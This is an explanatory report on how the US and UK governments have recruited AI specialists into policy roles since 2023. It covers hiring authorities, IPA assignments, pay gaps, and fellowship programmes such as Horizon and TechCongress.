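# How AI specialists have been recruited into government policy roles since 2023

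## Why governments lack AI specialists, and the routes by which they can enter

Since 2023 the US and UK governments have tried to bring AI specialists into policy work. Some advise ministers or members of Congress. Others draft rules, negotiate with foreign governments, or test new AI models so that officials know what the models can do. Some arrive through ordinary civil service recruitment, but much of the effort has gone into other routes: fellowships, which are fixed-term placements usually paid for by an outside body; hiring powers that let an agency skip parts of the normal process; and two institutes that the governments set up to examine AI systems. People in the field use the term "talent pipeline" for an organised route that finds AI specialists, prepares them and moves them into government posts.

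Governments' demand for AI specialists grew out of events that began in late 2022. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT that November. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle recalled that it became a household name "overnight". On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with instructions to "plan a national surge in AI talent in the Federal Government". The trade news site FedScoop reported these instructions and the creation of a task force to speed up and track the hiring. Two days after the order was signed, the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which focused on the risk from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Both governments announced institutes that week to test these models.

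The UK institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The US institute, also founded as an AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official language, announced that day in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). That autumn the institute's web page became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is one of vocabulary, since the order covers only non-statutory documents and defines the new term by the existing legal definition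 of AI, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new term reaches job titles in at least one department. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, describe a cable that extends it to emails, speeches and official titles.

### Policy roles and IT posts

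A policy role is a job helping officials or legislators make decisions about AI, whether by advising them, drafting law or guidance, negotiating, or evaluating models on their behalf. A job building or running a government's own computer systems is an IT role, even when the systems use AI. The two kinds of role need different people and have different shortages, but federal job classifications do not distinguish between them.

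A job advertisement from CAISI shows why AI policy specialists are hard to count by job series. The institute wanted someone for its Frontier Assessment team to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, track competition between countries, help other teams assess cyber, biological and chemical risks, and produce briefings for government. That is policy work by any reasonable reading, but the post is in the 2210 series, the federal code for information technology management, and applicants had to show IT-related experience demonstrating "customer service", among other things. A count of AI hires by job series would therefore group this evaluator with staff who maintain agency networks.

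In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced the US Tech Force, a programme of 1,000-person cohorts serving one or two years in technical roles across the agencies. It is much larger than any AI policy fellowship. Judging by that description, most of its members will do IT work, so counting them as policy specialists would greatly overstate the supply.

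### Pay, doctorates and slow hiring

Government pays AI specialists far less than industry does, though the most quoted comparison needs some care. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares federal pay ceilings with company salaries. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, stopped at $195,200. The Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of posts, most of them subject to Senate confirmation, stopped at $250,600. The brief gives a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers in industry. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects employees' reports of their own pay, and the brief's link leads to the page for a single company, Anthropic. It therefore reflects pay at the employers that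 a model-testing unit has to compete with, not pay across the software industry. An engineer on that median who moved to the top of the General Schedule would take a pay cut of about 60 per cent.

Agencies can supplement salaries with an annual award of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval, and bonuses of up to a quarter of salary, or half with approval. But OPM caps total pay for General Schedule staff, including these extras, at the same $250,600, and only a special designation called critical position pay can raise a post above it. The UK institute pays an allowance on top of civil service salaries to deal with the same problem. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies to satisfy conflict-of-interest rules. For someone whose employer pays largely in shares, that could be a bigger deterrent than the salary.

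Advocates of the fellowships often cite a different figure, that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs go into government. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, repeats it without a source or date in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, its case for funding one of the fellowship organisations. The figure most likely comes from the Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American computing departments. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* used that survey to put the government share at 0.67 per cent for 2021 graduates, and described the share as more or less flat over the preceding five years.

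The figure is out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), drawing on the same survey, puts the share of new AI PhDs going into government at 1.96 per cent for 2024, with about 63 per cent going to industry and 32 per cent to academia. The counts in the two reports' charts work out at two people out of 298 in 2021 and nine out of 459 in 2024, so a handful of job offers in a single year would change the percentage noticeably. The category "government" also doesn't separate policy advisers from researchers in federal laboratories. Both versions of the statistic support the claim that very few new AI PhDs choose government, but they can't show whether policy offices are getting better at recruiting them.

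Most federal posts are open only to US citizens, which narrows the field further. Non-residents earned 55 per cent of the AI software doctorates awarded in the United States in 2024 and 67 per cent of the master's degrees.

Lack of interest explains less of the shortage than one might expect. In an older survey by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, 31 per cent of AI PhDs from American universities said they would consider a government job, against 68 per cent who would consider a large company. Considering a job is not a commitment, and respondents could name several sectors, but 31 per cent is still far more than the 2 per cent who enter government. The Tech Force also drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, though these commit people to little. If many people are willing in principle but few arrive, pay and procedure are likelier obstacles.

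The effect of hiring procedure is harder to measure. Salvador and colleagues call federal hiring slow and blame rigid ranking rules, interview quotas and inflexible recruitment, but they don't give the delay in days. They also say that managers hesitate to hire unless the need is overwhelming, because career staff are difficult to dismiss. On their account, job protection makes federal careers attractive but also harder to enter, and most of the special routes work by giving up some of that protection.

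### The legal routes into government

Five routes matter for AI policy, and a specialist's position in government depends a good deal on which one he or she used.

| Route | Employer | Who pays | Length | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US competition | Agency | Agency | Usually permanent | Strong protection against dismissal after probation |
| Direct hire | Agency | Agency | Varies with the post | Weaker where the post carries a trial period |
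| IPA assignment | Home organisation, or the agency on a temporary appointment | Agency, home organisation or both | Up to two years, plus two more | A job to return to, but no claim on a federal one |
| Outside-funded congressional fellowship | Usually the sponsoring body | Sponsoring body | Fixed term, often about a year | None from Congress; the host office can end the arrangement |
| UK exception to open competition | Department, or the home employer for a secondee | Department, or as the parties agree | Usually up to two years | No permanent post without a later competition |

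In an ordinary federal competition, the agency advertises the post, checks applicants against minimum qualifications, scores and ranks those who pass, gives preference to military veterans, and sends the hiring manager a list of the top candidates. Congress and successive administrations built these rules to prevent favouritism. They suit posts with many comparable candidates, but a specialist in evaluating AI who has had an unusual career may score badly on a form that a personnel office designed for network administrators.

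Direct-hire authority removes the ranking. OPM can grant it where an agency faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, and on 29 December 2023 it did so government-wide for AI work. MeriTalk, another trade news site, reported that the authority covers IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers and program analysts, and that it lasts until 31 December 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner. Program analyst is the title closest to policy. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024) reports that OPM also authorized temporary appointments under Schedule A, a category of posts outside the competitive system, for people carrying out Biden's order. According to FedScoop's account of the memo, these were non-technical jobs that involved assessing agencies' AI capacity, studying the workforce and helping to bring in the technical staff. Trump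 revoked the order in January 2025, but the direct-hire authority remained in force, and Salvador and colleagues found agencies still using such powers for technical AI posts in 2026.

The CAISI advertisement was a direct-hire notice. Under its terms, the personnel office passes everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official, without scoring them or applying veterans' preference. The institute can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. But the recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job lapses unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". In that decision, the agency may weigh its own "needs and interests" as well as performance, so a new evaluator could lose the job because of a change in priorities. Direct hire also does not raise pay. Salvador and colleagues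 observe that it makes candidates easier to select once they have applied, but that attracting them is the greater challenge.

### Borrowing people under the IPA

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), an agency instead borrows someone whom another organisation already employs. Title 5 of the U.S. Code allows assignments from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres, and nonprofits whose principal functions include providing advice, research or education to governments or universities. An assignment can last two years, and the head of the agency may add up to two more. Salvador and colleagues at one point wrongly describe the IPA as limited to academia and the research centres, which leaves out nonprofits, the route by which most AI fellowships would use it.

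The receiving agency must first certify the nonprofit. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, bylaws, tax status and evidence of its principal function, and it can ask OPM to reconsider a refusal, according to the regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code. OPM stopped making certification decisions and collecting assignment agreements in 1997, so no central office has to approve each placement or routinely receives the paperwork. The person must also have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days, which prevents a nonprofit from hiring someone and immediately lending them to an agency.

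The parties then agree on pay and employment status. Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* notes that the agency may cover all, part or none of the assignee's salary and benefits. When it covers none, a donor to the nonprofit is in effect paying for a federal worker, which became the central issue in the later dispute over funders. Archived government guidance, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, describes two forms of assignment. A detailee remains an employee of the home organisation, under its leave rules. An appointee takes a temporary federal post outside the competitive system for two years, with a possible two more. Federal employees sent out under the Act must agree to serve in the civil service afterwards for as long as they were away. The Act places no such duty on people coming in, so an agency can spend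 four years training an assignee and have no right to further service from that person.

Other fields have used the IPA for years without much controversy. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal unit that runs trials of government programmes, has used it to bring in evaluators and data scientists from dozens of nonprofits and universities. The statute does not cover companies, so an engineer at an AI developer who wants to help a civilian agency must usually resign first or serve as a special government employee, a status that permits up to 130 days of federal work a year alongside a private job. Only the Pentagon has a standing exchange with private firms. Because so many AI specialists work at companies, the IPA reaches the smaller share of them, and it makes nonprofits that can hire specialists and lend them out more important than they would otherwise be.

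### Placements in Congress

The wording of the IPA gives little support to some press reports that it is also the legal basis for AI fellows on Capitol Hill. The Act's definition of "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several named bodies in the legislative branch: the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Government Publishing Office, the Botanic Garden, the Architect of the Capitol, and the Office of Technology Assessment, the technical advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. It does not list members' personal offices or committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's staff has little in common with the bodies already listed. Unless OPM adds these offices, the ethics rules of the House and the Senate govern the placements.

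The sponsor of a congressional fellowship usually employs the fellow or pays a stipend, while the member's office or committee that hosts the fellow provides a desk and assigns the work. The host gets a specialist at no cost to its budget, but the fellow receives no congressional salary and has no right to stay. The placement may also end if the member loses an election or a committee seat. Whether there are enough safeguards against a sponsor's influence depends on rules that each chamber writes and enforces for itself.

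### Exceptions to open competition in the UK

British law is stricter in principle. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, the regulator, decides which exceptions to allow. The most useful exceptions for AI specialists are temporary appointments and secondments, both normally limited to two years. On a temporary appointment, the department employs and pays the person directly. A secondee remains under contract to their home employer, which may be a company, university or charity, and the department and the employer agree who pays. A department can therefore borrow an engineer from a company, which the IPA does not allow an American agency to do. Anyone who enters by either route normally has to win a later open competition to get a permanent post.

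## How technology policy fellowships select, train and place people

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, runs the largest fellowship centred on AI and biotechnology. It picks people who know one of these fields, trains them part-time for about ten weeks and helps them find a host, which may be an agency, a congressional committee, the office of a member of Congress or a think tank. It then pays them to work there, usually for a year or two.

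Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, got the idea while recruiting staff for CSET in 2019. He kept meeting people who understood the technology very well but had no policy experience, he recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. A fellowship removes much of that risk for the host, because someone else screens the fellows, gives them introductory training, and pays their salaries while the host finds out whether they are good at the job.

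The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran the first round in 2022, before Horizon became a separate organisation. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy lists for that year, ten went to think tanks, research centres and advocacy groups, three to executive departments or agencies (Defense, Health and Human Services, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), and two to the Senate. Horizon still counts jobs both inside and outside government as placements, so its total is not the number of fellows who have worked in government.

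### Applying for the 2027 cohort

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's latest call for applications, which has a deadline of 30 August 2026. Applicants choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank) and answer written questions. Those who do well go on to interviews, a short paid work test and reference checks. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Training runs from January to March 2027, followed by the search for a host in April and May. Most fellows start in the summer, about ten months after they applied.

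Much of the selection happens before anyone applies. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Talent)*, a job advertisement from early 2026, Horizon keeps a database of hundreds of organisations and individuals that it asks to suggest promising candidates. Staff and contractors then assess the applications, and Horizon trains its graders to mark to a common standard. They consider applicants' interest in policy work, how well they speak and write, their knowledge of the technology, and their fit with particular roles. They also redirect people who applied to an unsuitable Horizon programme or narrowly missed selection.

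Applicants can meet Horizon's requirement for knowledge of the technology through coursework, research, policy writing or "deep self-study", and Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge above formal credentials. Its fellows have included historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers and data scientists. The fellowship therefore does less to relieve the shortage of AI PhDs in government than the statistic its advocates favour would suggest. Someone who knows a fair amount about AI and writes clear memos may suit a Senate office well, but an agency that wants to build tests for frontier models would have to check the individual fellow's background closely.

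Competition for places is stiff. Horizon reported well over 1,000 applications for its latest round, and it was preparing 35 fellows for placement in 2026. If everyone who was offered a place accepted, the acceptance rate was less than 3.5 per cent; a few refusals would make it slightly higher. A low rate is weak evidence of a strong field, because applying takes little effort and Horizon urges people who doubt their qualifications to try anyway.

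Applicants for the regular fellowship need the right to work in the United States, as Rutgers notes in its summary of the 2027 call, but they don't all need to be citizens. Under the 2023 rules, set out in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, permanent residents could apply, though they might be ineligible for any post that required a security clearance. Foreign students in their first year of post-graduation work permission could apply only for think tank places. Non-residents earn more than half of American AI software doctorates, so many of the most technically qualified candidates can use the programme to enter policy work in Washington but not to join the government.

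### What fellows earn

Horizon offers three levels of regular fellowship for 2027. In July 2026 it also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start in executive branch offices as soon as possible. That programme takes only US citizens and prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

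| Level | Usual full-time experience | Where fellows work | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | Think tanks only | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | Agencies, Congress or think tanks | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | Agencies, Congress or think tanks | $190,000 or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | Executive branch | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
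| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | Executive branch | From $250,000 |

Regular fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 towards moving to Washington. The salaries are annual rates, so a junior fellow, whose first term lasts six months, earns about $39,000 in that term before these extras. First terms at the other two levels last 12 months, and fellows at every level may be able to renew for a second term.

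The standard salary rose about 8 per cent in three years, from $105,000 for 2023 to $113,000 for 2026, and then another 15 per cent in one year, to $130,000 for 2027. Junior pay has risen much more slowly, from $70,000 to $78,000 over the whole period.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon did not match technology companies' pay because he wanted fellows to move into permanent public service, and a very generous stipend would attract people who would not accept a public salary in the long run. That reasoning fits less well with the 2027 senior salary, which starts only about $5,000 below the 2025 ceiling of the General Schedule. Horizon dropped it for the Rapid Response Fellowship, where senior fellows start at roughly the top of the Executive Schedule and would have to take a pay cut to stay on in almost any federal job. Horizon seems to have accepted this because the programme has a different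 purpose. It puts less weight on starting careers and more on recruiting people with relevant experience who can be useful on their first day.

### Training and matching

New fellows are assumed to know the technology already, so their training is about policy. It covers how the federal government works, how to write a memo and how to analyse a policy, and includes talks by people who have done the job. In 2023 it took seven to ten hours a week for ten weeks, plus two weekends, one of them in Washington. Participants could keep their jobs or continue their degrees, which matters to anyone who can't afford to resign before a host has accepted them.

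In 2023, Horizon's congressional fellows moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation, then had three weeks to find an office. They were paid throughout. For 2027, Horizon puts all tracks through the same part-time training and matching process. This is easier for people with jobs, but congressional fellows now receive no salary until their placements begin.

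Fellows and host offices choose each other. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them to the people who hire there, comments on their applications and holds practice interviews. The host then interviews the fellow and can say no. Horizon says most fellows receive more than one offer. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and some other people in Washington policy. All of them vouched for the Horizon team's ability to find good placements, but most were people for whom the process had worked.

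Horizon's placement rate looks perfect partly because of how the programme defines a fellow. Under the 2023 rules, trainees on the executive and think tank tracks had two months to find a host and left the programme if they failed. Only people with a host officially became "fellows", so a placement rate calculated among fellows would be 100 per cent however many trainees left. The share of finalists who found a place is more useful, and in 2022 it was 15 out of 15. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement posted in January, still gave a placement rate of 100 per cent. By the summer, in the call for 2027, Horizon described its matching rate as "nearly 100%". A few people may have missed out in between, but Horizon does not give a number.

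### The placement and the job afterwards

During the placement, Horizon checks in occasionally and offers career advice, but the host directs all of the fellow's work. Zwetsloot's examples of that work from the early cohorts ranged from auditing AI tools for equity to studying Russian biotechnology research. A fellow who renews for a second year can change hosts, for instance by moving from a think tank to Congress.

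A fellow who wants to stay in policy must then find a permanent job, and how hard that is depends on the host. A think tank or congressional office can hire a fellow directly if it has the money. An agency has to use one of the federal hiring routes, which some manage to do. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that two fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, received offers to continue their work in government. Horizon says that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to full-time policy or government roles, which again include jobs at think tanks.

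### How many people Horizon has placed

In a January 2026 advertisement, Horizon counted more than 80 fellows placed full-time since 2022 and another 35 in preparation. It also credited the fellowship with helping "100+" experts into posts, which fits the first figure only if it includes people who had not yet started. Subtracting the original 15 fellows from the 80 leaves at least 65 for the 2023 to 2025 cohorts, or about 22 a year. The 2026 cohort was therefore the largest yet, more than twice the size of the first. Horizon hasn't set a public target for 2027.

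A larger total, of more than 150 people moved into policy work, covers all of Horizon's programmes. It includes the fellows as well as people who found jobs after a workshop, some career advice or an introduction from Horizon's headhunters. Adding the two totals would therefore count the fellows twice. Fellows get months of preparation and at least half a year's salary, while others in the larger total may have had a few conversations and applied for an ordinary job.

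### Workshops, the Career Accelerator and the Leadership Network

Horizon's shorter programmes help people decide whether they want a policy career. In August 2026 it held a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised meetings with senior people from the administration, Capitol Hill and think tanks. The workshop ended a week before the fellowship deadline, so participants who decided on a policy career could apply immediately. Horizon expected to run at least three or four rounds of career workshops that year.

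Horizon's Career Accelerator is for people who need help getting into AI policy but don't need, or can't yet get, a full-time placement. The nine-month online program gives participants a mentor, career advice, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and notice of unadvertised jobs. Training is optional and takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks. The program is open to students, mid-career professionals and policy staff who want to move into AI. Horizon requires no minimum education or experience, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

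Participants can also apply for grants of up to $100,000 each. The money can support someone through an unpaid or low-paid policy job, pay for a course or conference, or cover a move to Washington for a particular post. In 2025 the limit was $50,000, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service excluded tuition fees, work equipment, and lobbying or campaign work on its funding form. Horizon judges each request by how much it expects the money to help the person's policy career.

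The typical grant is much smaller than the maximum. Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants across the Accelerator's first two cohorts, an average of roughly $5,500 per participant, including those who received nothing. When the Accelerator opened in April 2025, Horizon planned for about 150 applications and 15 places. It received almost 350 applications and admitted 28 people, about 8 per cent, then took about 45 in the second cohort, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* (2026). Horizon aimed to expand to 100 to 150 participants a year, or more, and at least $1 million in grants. At that size, the Accelerator would reach several times as many people as the fellowship, at a much lower cost per person.

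As of January 2026, Horizon had recently launched the AI Policy Leadership Network for senior people and planned a second round that year. The fellowship's new senior level offers people at a similar career stage a full-time placement.

### Fellowships at think tanks

Several other organisations use "fellowship" to mean something quite different. The Foundation for American Innovation runs an eight-week, part-time course for conservatives who already work in Washington policy. They keep their jobs and meet each week to discuss AI with technologists and policy experts. The summer 2026 round, advertised as the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, had 20 places. For winter 2027, the organisation has renamed the programme the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, adopting the administration's new vocabulary.

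This approach avoids most of the difficulties of placing people. The participants already have posts and supervisors, and some may have clearances, so they can use what they learn the following week. But eight weekly meetings can't make a legislative aide an AI specialist, and the course adds nobody to the government's staff. It also openly selects participants by political outlook, whereas Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology.

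RAND, a large policy research organisation that has hosted Horizon fellows, also recruits people for its own research. RAND's *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology* invites applications from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Fellows work on the centre's research topics with a RAND mentor. Their terms are typically six months, full-time or part-time, with renewals for up to three years (*Technology and Security Policy Fellows*). That is longer than Horizon allows and gives a researcher time to finish a substantial study. RAND also advertises for AI policy residents, at salaries from $110,900 to $183,300 (*AI Policy Resident*). Fellows and residents may brief officials or see their findings used in government, but they work for RAND.

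Shorter research fellowships take people earlier, while they are still finding out whether the field suits them. Fellows at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, carry out a project under an expert supervisor, either in Washington or remotely. Those in Washington get a desk and an extra $3,000, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has a similar programme there. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to both newcomers and experienced professionals from neighbouring fields, and fellows choose their own research projects.

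GovAI also runs the nearest British equivalent. Its 2026 UK fellows spent January to April on supervised research projects, some in subjects new to them, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). The programme does not place fellows in government departments, so those who want to work in Whitehall afterwards have to find a job there on their own. Horizon's matching service has no close counterpart in Britain, where departments and the UK institute do more of the recruiting themselves.

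### Where placements run into difficulty

Relatively few offices in Washington have taken a fellow. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, in a Congress of 535 voting members. One possible explanation is that offices are reluctant to host fellows, but Horizon says its own staff capacity is the biggest obstacle to expansion and reports strong demand from hiring managers. If that is right, more money for Horizon's staff would produce more placements. But the demand Horizon reports probably overstates the number of places, because an office that says it would like an AI expert still has to find that person a desk and a manager.

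Host offices may struggle to find a manager who can explain how the office works, hand out assignments and check drafts. Horizon's training shortens the time fellows need this guidance but does not eliminate it, because most have never worked in government. Small or new offices need fellows most but often have the least time to supervise them. Such placements can still go well, as when one early fellow helped run a free COVID test and mask programme in a new office at the Department of Health and Human Services. Zwetsloot thought the office might otherwise have had trouble finding staff.

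Security clearances cause another delay. Some of the offices most concerned with AI security require one, and a fellow who has never held a clearance must wait for the government to investigate. Horizon starts paying when the placement begins, so during the wait the fellow has to keep an old job or live on savings. If the fellow starts on unclassified work instead, part of a 12-month term may pass before they can read the classified documents most important to the job. The Rapid Response Fellowship shortens the delay by preferring people who already have a clearance, but this favours those who have worked in national security.

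A change of president can disrupt a fellowship. A fellow who began a year at an agency in the summer of 2024 was about halfway through when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. Fellows assigned to help carry out that order would have needed new assignments from managers who were themselves waiting for instructions. Outside pay offers some protection, since an agency's budget cut does not stop the salary, and a fellow with a second term can move to another host. But new political appointees may not want an adviser their predecessors chose. The 2027 cohort could face the same problem, since a fellow who starts that summer and renews for a second year will still be in post when the next president takes office in January 2029.

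## Technical specialists in congressional offices

The average House member had eight staff in Washington in 2023, and the average senator had 25 in 2022, according to Congressional Research Service figures in Roll Call's *Trump purge threat hangs over usual post-election staff shuffle* (2024). These staff have to cover every subject Congress votes on, as well as the member's press and schedule, so the aide who handles AI usually handles several other things too. A technology fellow gives the office someone who already knows AI.

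### What a technical adviser does

In a member's office, the adviser normally reports to the legislative director, who oversees all the policy work. On a committee, the adviser normally reports to the staff director. TechCongress (2026), a nonprofit that places technologists in both kinds of office, lists the duties in its call for 2027 fellows: researching policy, explaining it to members and staff, writing legislation, preparing hearings and investigations, and building coalitions.

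Much of this work starts with a memo that summarises an issue for the member and recommends a response. When a company asks the member to change a line in a bill because it says compliance would be technically impossible, an aide without a technical background has to take the company's word for it or ask others, while an engineer can often judge the claim the same afternoon.

Before a hearing, the adviser helps find witnesses, briefs the member and drafts questions. Each member gets only a few minutes, and a practised witness can fill them with generalities. If a senator asks the head of an AI company whether it tests its models for safety, the executive will say yes. The senator is more likely to learn something by asking which tests the company ran before its last release and whether any of them delayed the release, but someone on the staff has to know what such tests can show.

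Each chamber employs lawyers who put bills into legal form, but a member's own staff work out what the text should do. In AI bills, a lot of that depends on definitions. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading AI models against safety standards, according to a Reuters report reprinted as Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Her staff will have to decide which models count as leading. They could go by the computing power used in training, which is easy to check but goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. They could also go by what a model can do, which would last longer but requires someone to measure it. A technical adviser should be able to explain that choice before the member makes it.

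The bill then needs supporters. Staff in different offices exchange drafts, find out which clauses other members object to, and settle what they can before the members get involved. Offices also write joint letters to companies and agencies. A letter has no legal force, but it takes far less time than a bill.

New fellows learn much of this on the job. Julie Lin, a Microsoft hardware engineer who became a fellow in 2022, told TechCongress (2026) that a big technology company had a document for everything, while people on Capitol Hill passed on what they knew by word of mouth and some of it got lost. She said it was often unclear, even from the inside, why a bill had suddenly gained momentum.

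### Why committee posts matter more

Any member can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further unless a committee takes them up. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing and a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. In the House, the Rules Committee then decides which amendments the full chamber may consider, and the majority party can use this power to block the minority's amendments.

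Committees have been especially important for AI because their leaders negotiate what goes into the annual defence bill. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has taken place within that bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. A chair with jurisdiction over a provision can hold it up. In early December 2026, three bills restricting chip exports were waiting to join the next defence bill. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. An adviser on Scott's committee staff might have influenced the text at that stage, but an adviser to a senator on none of the committees involved would have had much less chance, however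 expert.

A technical adviser on a committee works for its staff director, who also has a large say in strategy. Staff directors often "have the ear and trust of the chair", Kelly Dittmar of Rutgers University said in Bloomberg Government's *Men Run Most Powerful Committees Despite Rise of Women in House*.

### TechCongress

Travis Moore worked for a Democratic member of the House for six years and was "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up", he recalled in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). In 2015 he founded TechCongress, modeled on a health policy fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Its fellows have served since 2016, according to Tech Jobs for Good's *TechCongress*. By February 2026 it had placed about 140 people.

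The programme has not grown along with political interest in AI. It planned to place 24 people in 2023, according to TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). When applications for the 2026 cohort opened, TechCongress (2025) announced that it had placed 14 people in 2025 and hoped to place 20 in 2026. Sixteen people arrived for orientation in January 2026 and 15 took up posts. TechCongress at one point accepted late applications for that cohort without advertising them widely, so it probably still had places to fill. A general lack of applicants seems unlikely to explain the unfilled places, since Moore put the usual number at 200 to 300 per cycle in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress*.

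TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* gives the 2026 fellows' offices and portfolios:

| Host office | Party | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority staff | Republican | Export controls, semiconductors |
| House Select Committee on China, majority staff | Republican | AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics |
| House Oversight Committee, minority staff | Democratic | Federal technology oversight, including AI, privacy and cybersecurity |
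| House Judiciary Committee, minority staff | Democratic | AI, intellectual property, antitrust, surveillance |
| House Appropriations Committee | Not given | Tracking of proceedings, committee modernisation |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Democratic | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection |
| Sen. Brian Schatz | Democratic | AI governance, online safety, privacy, Senate modernisation |
| Sen. Mark Warner | Democratic | AI and the future of work, government performance, AI tools for staff |
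| Sen. Mike Rounds | Republican | AI, data, quantum technology, workforce |
| Sen. Eric Schmitt | Republican | AI and other technology for national security |
| Rep. Doris Matsui | Democratic | Energy, environment, technology |
| Rep. Julie Fedorchak | Republican | AI and energy, including data centres |
| Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Democratic | AI regulation, data centres, automation, privacy |
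| Rep. Lori Trahan | Democratic | Consumer protection, mainly privacy |
| Rep. Matt Van Epps | Republican | Science, space, cybersecurity, energy, environment, finance, trade, education |

Nine of the fellows' 15 portfolios mention AI. Five fellows joined House committees, but none joined a Senate committee, although much of the AI legislation that the fellows' sponsors cite came from the Senate. The fellows are split nearly evenly between the two parties, in line with TechCongress's policy of sending equal numbers to each.

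TechCongress recruits for technology in general. Khan (2026) reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that its definition of a technologist has widened over the years to include journalists, geneticists and economists, and that its current focus areas are climate and energy, government innovation, and science. The fellows described in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* include a cryptography architect from LinkedIn, a former head of responsible AI at GitHub and a consultant who worked on the US Coast Guard's first computer vision model for its aircraft. Others had worked on software testing and teenagers' safety at Google and Meta. None of the biographies mentions training or testing frontier models. An office that wanted advice on testing these models would have a capable generalist who could read the research and call the right people. That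 may well be enough for a hearing but less adequate for drafting a technical standard.

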